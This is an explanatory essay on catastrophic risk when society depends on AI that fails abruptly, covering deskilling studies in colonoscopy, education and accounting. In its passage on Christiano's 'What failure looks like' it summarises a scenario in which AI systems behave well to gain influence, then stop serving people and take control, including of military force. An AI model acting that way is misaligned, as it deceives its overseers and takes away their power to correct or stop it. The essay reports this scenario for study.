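# Catastrophic risk from societal dependence on AI that later fails abruptly

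## The threat model and where it comes from

Societal dependence on AI means that hospitals, utilities, banks, governments and other institutions can no longer do essential work without artificial intelligence. Some researchers think this could end in catastrophe if institutions hand work over to AI, gradually lose the people and procedures that could do it without AI, and then the AI suddenly becomes unavailable or turns out to have been making the same mistake everywhere. No catastrophe of this kind has happened. The case for taking the possibility seriously rests on reasoning about how one could unfold and on smaller failures, many in older technologies, that resemble parts of that sequence.

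In a hypothetical case, a hospital network, a regional grid operator and a bank all buy the same AI service. The hospitals use it to schedule staff and check prescriptions, the grid operator to forecast demand and plan which power stations will run, and the bank to screen payments for fraud. It works well for six years, during which the hospitals let their schedulers go, the grid operator's last two forecasters retire, and the bank closes the department that reviewed suspicious payments. Then the service goes down for two weeks.

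For a couple of days everyone copes. The hospitals reuse last week's rota, the grid operator runs extra power stations to be safe, and the bank lets small payments through and holds the rest. By the fifth day the held payments include the wages of the temporary staff who are doing the hospitals' scheduling by hand, and a payment to a power station's fuel supplier. On a cold evening the improvised forecast is wrong and part of the region loses power. Managers call retired colleagues, but some have forgotten the procedures, which refer to software that nobody has a licence for any more. The result could be a bad fortnight or something far worse, depending on details such as how much diesel the hospitals keep for their generators.

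### The six links

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how some harm could come about. This one has six links, and a catastrophe needs all of them:

1. Essential functions depend on AI.
2. Fallback capacity falls below what those functions need. Fallback capacity means the people, skills, records, tools and procedures with which an institution can do a task when the AI is gone.
3. The failure strikes many users at once.
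4. The failure outlasts the buffers. A buffer is whatever keeps a service going for a while after a failure, such as stocks, batteries, cash or spare time.
5. Harm spreads between sectors.
6. Recovery fails or comes too late.

An institution can lose fallback capacity by dismissing people and throwing out tools. It can also lose it through deskilling, in which a person or an organisation loses an ability because a machine does the task. Unlike dismissals, deskilling may not show up in the accounts, since the same people are still employed but can do less than they used to.

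When many users fail at once, it is usually because their failures were not independent. A correlated failure is one in which several systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that each of ten hospitals loses its AI on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten lose it on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten rent the same service and the fault is always in that service, the chance is one in a hundred. The shared service is then a common cause, which is a single fault, supplier, input or event that makes several systems fail.

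A cascade is a failure that spreads because one system depends on another, as a hospital depends on the grid and the grid depends on a bank to pay for fuel. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that building AI into infrastructure could let a local disruption cascade across previously unconnected domains. One of its experts describes AI being used along the whole oil and gas chain, from exploration to leak detection. This is decent evidence that such connections exist, but much weaker evidence that a disruption would cascade through them.

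All six links have to hold, so the probability of the whole chain is the probability of the first link multiplied by that of each later link, given that the earlier ones have held. Six links at even odds come to one in sixty-four. Because the links share causes, a link that looks unlikely on its own can be a good deal more likely once the earlier ones are in place. For example, a firm that saves money by giving work to AI is quite likely to save money on spare staff, stocks and a second supplier too. Multiplying six separate estimates that ignore these shared causes could therefore understate the risk.

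*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and allows eventual recovery. That definition is too broad for this threat model, because a long outage at a large AI company could affect that many people without killing any of them. A better definition of catastrophe here is the death of a large share of the population of a country or of the world, or a collapse from which society does not recover. Such a collapse may be very hard to bring about, and the chapter cites an argument that it is possible but extremely improbable.

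### Outages and silent errors

AI can fail through an outage, in which the system stops and its users know it, or through a silent error, in which it keeps running but gives wrong results that nobody has yet noticed. The invented case was an outage. With a silent error, every hospital that used the service might have kept getting approval for a dose slightly too high for patients with weak kidneys.

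To cope with an outage, an institution needs enough people who can do the work, have practised it recently, and have records they can read without the AI. They do not need to be good at detecting faults, because an outage is obvious. Silent errors have to be noticed first, for example by a pharmacist who works out a sample of doses from scratch, or through a second method of calculation that does not share the faults of the main one. Standby staff are no help if nobody knows to call them in. Five good auditors might find an error in a bank's fraud screening within a week but be unable to do the screening themselves. An institution can therefore be well prepared for outages and almost defenceless against silent errors, or the other way round.

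A silent error can also turn into an outage. Once people discover the error, they may have to switch the system off, and then they have all the problems of an outage plus years of decisions to find and correct. Or they may conclude that switching it off would do too much harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) suggests that once AI systems are part of power grids or the internet, many people may be unwilling to keep an easy way of deactivating them, because deactivation would threaten the reliability of the service.

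Engineers knew about silent errors long before modern AI. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of industrial plants. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. She advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". She doubted that human monitoring would solve the problem, because after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch on a display where almost nothing happens. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it.

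This advice conflicts slightly with graceful degradation, in which a faulty system loses its functions step by step, least important first, instead of collapsing completely. Bainbridge thought graceful degradation was a bad aim for computers because a machine that gets gradually worse is hard to monitor. The two ideas are compatible if the system drops one function at a time and sounds an alarm at each step.

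How much fallback a service needs depends partly on whether it has a safe state, a condition in which it can stop without doing harm. An airline can hold its aircraft on the ground, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop, and neither can an intensive care ward. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutdown is simple and cheap. For processes that can fail within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

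### Where the idea comes from

E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who live alone in underground rooms and depend on a worldwide Machine for everything. They die when it breaks down because nobody remembers how to repair it.

Bainbridge also made a more careful argument, which came out of the process industries (chemical works and similar plants). She wrote that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the hardest one, taking over when the automatic system cannot cope. Automation also removes the daily practice that would prepare operators for this.

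She worked through what the operator loses, starting with manual skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again, and may set the process swinging during an emergency. Operators also lose knowledge of the process, because people easily retrieve only what they use often, and classroom teaching does not stick without practice. Finally, they lose their sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over at once can't do that. Since a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, it requires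 more skill than average from an operator who has less than average.

Two of her remarks apply to more than the individual operator. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, the first years of automation are a misleading test of how well a plant can cope when the automation fails, because people who can run it manually still work there. She also remarked that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. A manager will find that spending hard to justify for a machine that has not failed in five years.

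Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is short and relies mostly on reasoning, though later experiments have measured some of the skill loss by taking away people's AI help. The paper also considers only one plant at a time. If one chemical plant fails, others nearby can still run, and Bainbridge had no reason to consider what would happen if every plant failed in the same week.

Paul Christiano did ask a question of that kind about society as a whole, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In the slower of the post's two stories, AI becomes very good at goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, while people lose control over the things they actually care about. In the more violent story, AI systems seek influence. Training may produce such systems by accident, because performing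 well in training helps a system gain influence. For a long time they are useful and look harmless, and society comes to depend on them more and more. Eventually, he writes, people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

Christiano thinks the failure would probably start when society was already weakened by a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would go wrong in response to some local shock and make it bigger. That would push other systems into situations unlike any in their training, and they would start to fail as well. Frightened people would make things worse. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large, deliberate and possibly very expensive effort to reduce their dependence on brittle machines. He adds that a society that is good at catching small failures early may never have a medium-sized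 one, and so may get no clear signal of how exposed it is, a problem much like the one at Bainbridge's reliable plants.

In Christiano's version, the systems stop serving people because their incentives change. Good behaviour is the best way for them to gain influence while institutions are strong, but not once society can no longer recover from a failure. The wider threat model does not require a change in incentives, since a bad software update or a fire in a data centre would be enough to start the failure if the other links were in place. I expect this makes the wider version easier to trigger but also easier to survive, because people can repair a data centre without opposition, whereas in Christiano's scenario they probably cannot get rid of the powerful systems.

 

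The post contains no data, and Christiano does not present it as a forecast. He notes that any precise picture of a catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. His median outcome, given in the comments, is that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Enfeeblement

A third strand of writing concerns enfeeblement, humanity's long-run loss of the ability to run its own affairs because AI runs them. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list it among the social conditions that make other disasters more likely. In their account, people and institutions with weakened judgement inherit hazardous technologies from more capable generations and mismanage them. They propose that societies track attention span, numeracy, literacy and working memory to detect a general decline.

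The computer scientist Stuart Russell has done most to spread the term. His book *Human Compatible* (2019), quoted in Rousse's *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), describes people becoming "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". His *If We Succeed* (2022) connects this future with Forster's story and explains why good design might not prevent it. Well-designed machines might stand back and make people exert themselves, but exertion is tiring, and people would be tempted to build machines that help a little too much. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent. He argues that they did so because they had to, and that the habit might decay fast once the need was gone.

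Hendrycks and colleagues add competition to the threat model. Companies that keep human workers lose to companies that replace them, and as AI makes the world faster and more complicated, the only workable answer to each new difficulty may be more AI. Grey and Segerie likewise describe a loop in which each decision to delegate is sensible on its own but makes the next one harder to avoid, until going back is practically impossible. These accounts of incentives are plausible, but none of them establishes how fast the loss would happen or whether people would stop it halfway.

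Enfeeblement is also a far broader concept than the threat model requires. Humanity could remain generally competent and still be in trouble if a few thousand specialists in power, water and payments had lost their skills.

### How it differs from takeover and gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control, because people lose their influence little by little while the AI keeps working as intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests largely because they need human workers, taxpayers and citizens. If AI replaces people in those roles, economies and states will be under much less pressure to look after them. This can happen without anything breaking, even while the economy is booming.

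Abrupt failure is close to the opposite case, since the harm begins when the AI stops working or turns out not to have been working properly. Christiano's version is a borderline case. Carl Shulman, commenting under Christiano's post, complained that readers were missing that it ends with AI in control of military force, and Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the influence-seeking story.

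These risks need different remedies. Better alignment would remove Christiano's trigger but would not help with a data centre fire. Trained standby staff would help after a fire, but they would not restore the political influence of people whose labour the economy no longer needs.

Gradual disempowerment and abrupt failure share some causes. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms stop training for a task and students stop learning it because they expect it to be automated, although no machine can do it well yet. Fallback capacity could then start to fall before dependence starts to rise. Slow decline can also lead to sudden failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weakens resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

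### Use and dependence

Surveys of AI at work mostly measure the share of firms that have adopted it or the share of employees who use it every day. These figures are a poor guide to dependence because they don't measure how much harm losing the AI would cause. An office where everyone drafts emails with AI would count as a heavier user than a water company with a single AI system used by one engineer. But two weeks without AI would only be an annoyance for the office, while the water company might be unable to treat its water safely.

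How dependent people are on AI depends on how much of the work they could still do, and how well, after a day, a week or a month without it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which sets out a resilience framework for firms, offers a usable test: human oversight counts as protection only if the firm has staff assigned to take over, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise often enough to stay able. If a firm has scrapped its manual process or let it atrophy, the fallback is "fictional", even if the firm's risk register lists one. A firm can check its payroll to see whether it has the staff, but it needs an experiment or an outage to find out whether they can still do the job.

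## What happens to people when AI help is taken away

In the winter of 2021–22, four endoscopy centres in Poland unintentionally came close to running such an experiment. They had joined a trial of AI in colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. The AI processes the same video the doctor is watching and marks anything that looks like a polyp. It ran on some days and not on others, so doctors who had got used to it repeatedly had to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-free examinations from the three months after the AI arrived with examinations from the three months before.

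They compared adenoma detection rates. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Nobody can count the adenomas a doctor misses, but if two doctors see similar patients and one has a lower rate, that doctor is probably missing more. The rate also depends heavily on the patients. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones.

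Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, or 22.4%. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

If the AI caused the whole fall in detection, about six in every hundred patients went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. That matters a good deal to those patients, but it is a more modest loss of fallback capacity, since the doctors kept about four-fifths of their old detection rate. They also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at about the same rate as before (0.063 per examination against 0.062), although these are too rare for a precise comparison.

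### Why the Polish rate may have fallen

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time, and on 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres gave the free slots to patients on their waiting lists, and their diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors with a heavier workload might have been more tired or had less time. But those totals include only diagnostic examinations, so if the same doctors had been doing screening examinations until January, they may not have been much busier overall.

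A change in the patients is harder to dismiss. The share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, the estimated effect of the AI hardly changed. But they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and people from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways other than age and sex. The Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some such bias probably remains. She also points out that the study lacks withdrawal times, the time each doctor spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

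Chance is a poor explanation for the whole fall, because a difference this large would turn up less than once in a hundred times if nothing had changed. It could still explain part of it, because the largest falls came at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually good results tend to be followed by ordinary ones. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the fourteen men, and the men's fall could easily be luck. Such a large difference between the two groups is odd if AI dulls doctors' attention in general.

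The detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had managed before they had any AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors had got worse. They suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. But adenomas may have been rarer among that winter's patients, which would have lowered the rate with the AI on or off, even if no doctor had lost any skill.

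### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and trying less hard

Osmani also doubted that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether the doctors had only changed their habits. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call this kind of change "skill reallocation". Doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and focus more on other tasks, such as bringing hidden parts of the bowel into view. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

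Two other correspondents, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, were more worried. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was helping, and took this to mean that the doctors were waiting for the AI's marker instead of searching. A doctor who kept that habit without AI would miss growths they could still recognise. In the reply printed after van de Sande and colleagues' letter, the Polish researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

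The disagreement is partly about what counts as deskilling. Someone who does worse without AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may just be trying less hard for a while. All three can produce the same test score, but they need different remedies. People who have lost a skill need practice, while those who never learned it need teaching, perhaps for years, from somebody who can still do the work. People who are trying less hard may need only a clear warning that the AI is off and a reason to care. In a two-week outage at a hospital, this last group would probably recover within a day or so, while staff who never learned the skill would still lack it when the outage ended.

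To tell whether people have lost a skill, never learned it, or are just making less effort, a researcher would have to test the same people before they used AI, again when it was taken away, and again some time later with something at stake. The Polish study roughly did the first two. Its doctors clearly had the skill before they used AI, which rules out their never having learned it. But the AI was repeatedly switched back on, and nobody tested the doctors after a long break from it, so the results could reflect either lost skill or less careful searching.

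### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a study in Norway, did include a break from AI. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is cruder than the adenoma detection rate but doesn't require laboratory analysis.

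The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after it was taken away. For the seven less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. So the AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after AI was significantly different from its rate before.

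This is only partly reassuring. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one, to a rise of about two. These doctors had also got no measurable benefit from the AI. They may never have relied on it, in which case they had little to lose. The beginners did benefit, but by the last phase they had many more months of practice, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies in that phase.

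Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore wear off once the AI is gone. If so, staff would perform worst in the first days of an outage and then improve without retraining.

A longer study does not fit this explanation well. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving in their examinations without AI, and doctors who started with low rates showed no significant change. Like the Polish doctors, they were using AI throughout, but their unaided work did not get worse. In Poland, by contrast,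 detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Okumura's study was not randomised either, and Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve or decline over three years for other reasons.

Weak evidence suggests that learning with AI can even leave people better off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies than trainees who learned conventionally. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

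Together, these studies make it less likely that a few months of AI use seriously damages an experienced doctor's ability to find polyps. They do not rule out a smaller loss, and nobody has yet repeated the Polish study with doctors randomly assigned to use AI or not.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with a total of 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, that gradually got harder. About half had an AI assistant, GPT-5, in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. After twelve problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and both groups were given the same three problems to do without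 help.

The second trial repeated this with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants could skip any problem. The table gives their results on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
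|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first trial is probably inflated. Liu and colleagues removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could solve that many without knowing any arithmetic. The control group lost 43 of 163 people before the analysis, while the AI group lost 6 of 191. The pretest fixed this in the second trial, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipping also became too small to distinguish from chance, although it was clear again in the reading trial.

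How people used the AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. At the end of the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% said they had mainly asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. Those who had not used the AI solved 89%. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Their pretest scores were similar, but the pretest was only three easy sums and may not have measured conscientiousness. Conscientious people may be less inclined both to ask for answers and to give up. Liu and colleagues accept that how people used the AI may not have caused these differences.

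These trials show reduced effort mixed with missed practice, not the loss of a skill, since nobody forgets how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. Skipping is a fairly clean sign of reduced effort, because participants knew there was no penalty for a wrong answer. In all three trials, though, the extra skipping can account for at most about half of the gap in problems solved. Wrong answers make up the rest. Some of these may have come from carelessness, but missed practice may also have contributed, because the control group had just spent ten minutes practising, with the correct solution shown after every mistake, and the people who copied answers had not.

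Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone starts to feel like too much trouble. That is plausible for volunteers whose pay did not depend on correct answers, but a pharmacist checking doses by hand during an outage has much stronger reasons to keep going.

### Programmers who never learned

The clearest evidence that AI stops people from gaining a skill comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, while the rest had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

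The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, out of 27, than the group without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap than 4.15 points would give. The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone in the AI group finished, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

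Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything. They were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors. They took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, about the same as people who had no AI. The two people who scored best, averaging 86%, had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the code until they understood it. The groups are too small to prove much on their own, but the pattern is consistent with the difference between answers and hints in the fractions trial.

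The widest gap on the quiz was in debugging, or finding what is wrong with a piece of code. This is probably because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, typically three against one for the AI group, and had to work out what each one meant. The gap is worrying because a programmer who cannot debug can do little when the AI is down and is less likely to notice its mistakes when it is working.

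These programmers learned less, but they lost no skills they already had. If people learn less in this way over a whole career, it is a greater threat to fallback capacity than veterans getting rusty, because a hospital can give its veterans a refresher course but cannot refresh what its younger staff never knew. Bainbridge's warning about the operators who come after the first generation applies directly. It is uncertain whether the effect does last over a career, since the experiment took about an hour and its participants had no need to know Trio afterwards. On the other hand, they used a chatbot that answered questions, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which do the whole job with less human involvement.

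Liu and colleagues cite two education trials with similar results. In one, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to tutor them prevented part of the harm. In the other, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse in later tests.

An employer can also be vulnerable to an AI outage even if using AI has not made its workers less skilled. Shen and Tamkin describe a study in which consultants with no technical background could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. None of the consultants had become less skilled, but a firm that relied on them for data science would have had no one to do it during an outage. A survey looking for deskilling would not have detected this risk.

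When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%, so the researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and record people's screens. An employer who runs a drill without AI may have the same trouble, and may conclude that staff can cope without it when some of them are still using a chatbot on their phones.

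### How long the loss lasts

Nobody knows how fast people recover. Liu and colleagues tested their participants within minutes of removing the AI and say they cannot tell whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz only once. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors for the longest period after AI was removed, but they combined all the examinations from the last phase into one figure for each group. That figure could look normal even if detection dropped for the first two weeks, which matter most in an outage, and then recovered.

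The effects of years of heavy use are just as unclear. The effects in the short trials might build up, as Liu and colleagues fear, or people might adapt and learn when to do the work themselves. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in medical diagnosis, found only one study, the Polish one, in which doctors' unaided performance fell after routine AI use. It concluded that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. Sánchez, the sole author, chose the studies by judgement, so the review may have missed some, but there is hardly more published work on other professions.

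Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. Hospitals could get some evidence sooner from their own records. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and track doctors' results with and without AI separately. If hospitals also recorded how long each doctor had worked without AI before each examination, they could see how quickly detection recovers.

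## An accounting firm that switched off its software

In 2015 a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees got rid of a program that had done one awkward part of its accounting for years. Its accountants had to do the work by hand again, and they were still struggling with it more than a year later. The experiments on doctors and programmers tested individuals, but this case shows what happened to a whole department.

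Researchers discovered the case by accident in November 2016, when they visited the company, which they call AccComp, to ask accountants what they thought of automation. Three experienced accountants said they now had trouble with a task the old software used to do. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) is based on 18 interviews, the last in April 2017. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews with 16 people and covers the case up to September 2020. Thirteen of the 16 worked at AccComp, two for the software's supplier, and one for the national association of accounting firms.

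Only four of these people had lost skills themselves, and nobody tested them before, during or after their years with the software. The evidence is therefore mostly what people remembered, sometimes years later. But the researchers interviewed each of the four between two and four times and questioned them about inconsistencies, and their accounts agreed.

### What the software did

AccComp keeps the books for other companies, including energy companies that own a lot of expensive equipment. When a company buys a machine, its accountants spread the cost over several years, which is called depreciation. Accounting rules and tax rules can give different amounts for the same machine. If a company writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts this year but €25,000 on its tax return, somebody has to record the €15,000 difference and track it in later years, or the books will gradually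 stop matching. Finnish law gives little practical advice on this, so accountants learn it mainly by doing it.

AccComp's accountants did much of this work by hand until 2008, when the company bought a specialised program. An accountant entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the amounts, recorded the differences and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. The supplier updated it whenever the law changed. It also provided answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant, whom the researchers call Mary, remembered simply copying and pasting them.

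Rinta-Kahila and colleagues use the term "cognitive automation" for both machine learning and software that follows fixed rules. The firm's program seems to have followed fixed rules, and the accountants said it did not make mistakes. Today's AI does make mistakes, which might keep its users more alert.

In 2015 senior managers decided that the whole company should use one accounting system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, and the managers did not realise how much of the work the old program had been doing. The accountants asked for some of the old program's features to be added. The managers ignored some of these requests, and the accountants didn't know to ask for other features. One accountant recalled hearing that the managers had decided to leave out a "luxury feature", which was the function that recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax returns.

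### An outage that caused a silent error

After the switch, nobody recorded the differences by hand, because the accountants did not know the old program had been recording them. Some months later, the tax office and AccComp's clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. One accountant said it took a year to find the cause, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that two years of entries were missing. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old program's supplier, who traced the differences and produced correct reports. Another accountant believed the company would otherwise have faced sanctions.

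This was a planned outage, and everyone knew the program was gone. But it led to a silent error because the people who took over the work didn't know everything it included. Standby staff could make the same mistake in an AI outage. They might do well at every task they knew about but leave out something the AI had been doing in the background.

The accountants also struggled with tasks they did know about, such as calculating less common kinds of depreciation. Carol, the head of the unit, once asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said the program's report.

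Some of the trouble came from extra work rather than lost skill. Sue, who had 15 years at the company, went from handling fixed assets on the side to spending most of her time on them. She had also partly forgotten how to do the task, and Amy had never fully learned it because she joined at about the time the program arrived. Tax rules change nearly every year, so even an accountant who remembered everything from 2008 would have been out of date by 2015. The experiments were too short to detect this last problem.

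### How the loss went unnoticed

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a feedback loop that starts with a burdensome task. People can make the task easier by getting better at it, which takes years, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. AccComp's accountants relied on the software, which worked so well that they stopped worrying about it.

The accountants then became less attentive. They rarely opened the help function that explained how the program reached its figures. Amy stopped listening during training on new tax rules because the program would apply them anyway. The accountants also sent reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. As a result, they forgot some of what they knew and learned little. The task became harder to do without the software, which gave them more reason to rely on it.

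The last step is less obvious than the others because the task did not feel any harder while the program was running. But people who no longer understand a calculation cannot check it properly, so they are more likely to accept whatever the software produces. The interviews partly support this. The researchers noted that the accountants found it difficult to judge the program's results without understanding the process. Going back to manual work also became harder each year, although nobody would notice until the company tried it.

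A second loop involved managers. The software saved time, which improved the company's results, so they saw little reason to spend money on preserving the old skills. AccComp did take one precaution by making one accountant the "key user", who went to outside training sessions and passed on what they had learned. But the other accountants did not have to attend these sessions, and nobody tested them.

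To the managers, all the signs were good. The tax office had often queried AccComp's reports, but it almost stopped once the firm was using the program. Accountants could now submit correct reports whether or not they understood them, so managers couldn't judge their skill from the quality of their work. People at AccComp had raised the possibility that skills were being lost, but nobody acted on it.

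The program's explanations may even have made things worse. The accountants seldom read them but found their presence reassuring. A manager who buys an AI system because it explains its decisions should probably check whether anyone reads the explanations.

The loop is plausible, but the case does not prove that each step caused the next. The researchers developed the loop after the events by adapting a standard model of quick fixes that undermine lasting solutions, as when tired people drink coffee instead of sleeping more. They showed it to four people at two other accounting firms, who found it convincing. A proper test would measure the same workers' attention and skill repeatedly over several years.

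### What an organisation can forget

Organisational memory is the know-how that an organisation holds in its people, documents, tools and routines. An organisation can lose much of it even if its staff are competent. At AccComp, most of the knowledge about fixed assets was in the program and in the head of the key user. The company lost both at about the same time, because the key user, who was unhappy about the decision to drop the program, left soon afterwards.

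The firm had also lost its means of training new people. Accountants learn this work by doing it, and after 2008 there was little of it left for newcomers to do. Amy and Mary were legally responsible for the fixed-asset records of many clients but had never had to master the difficult cases. After the switch, the accountants had to write new manuals to preserve what they had relearned.

Manuals are more useful if they give the reason for each step. For example, a manual might require accountants to record the difference between two figures every year. If it doesn't mention that skipping this step makes the balance sheet wrong, someone may eventually drop it to save time, much as AccComp's managers dropped their "luxury feature".

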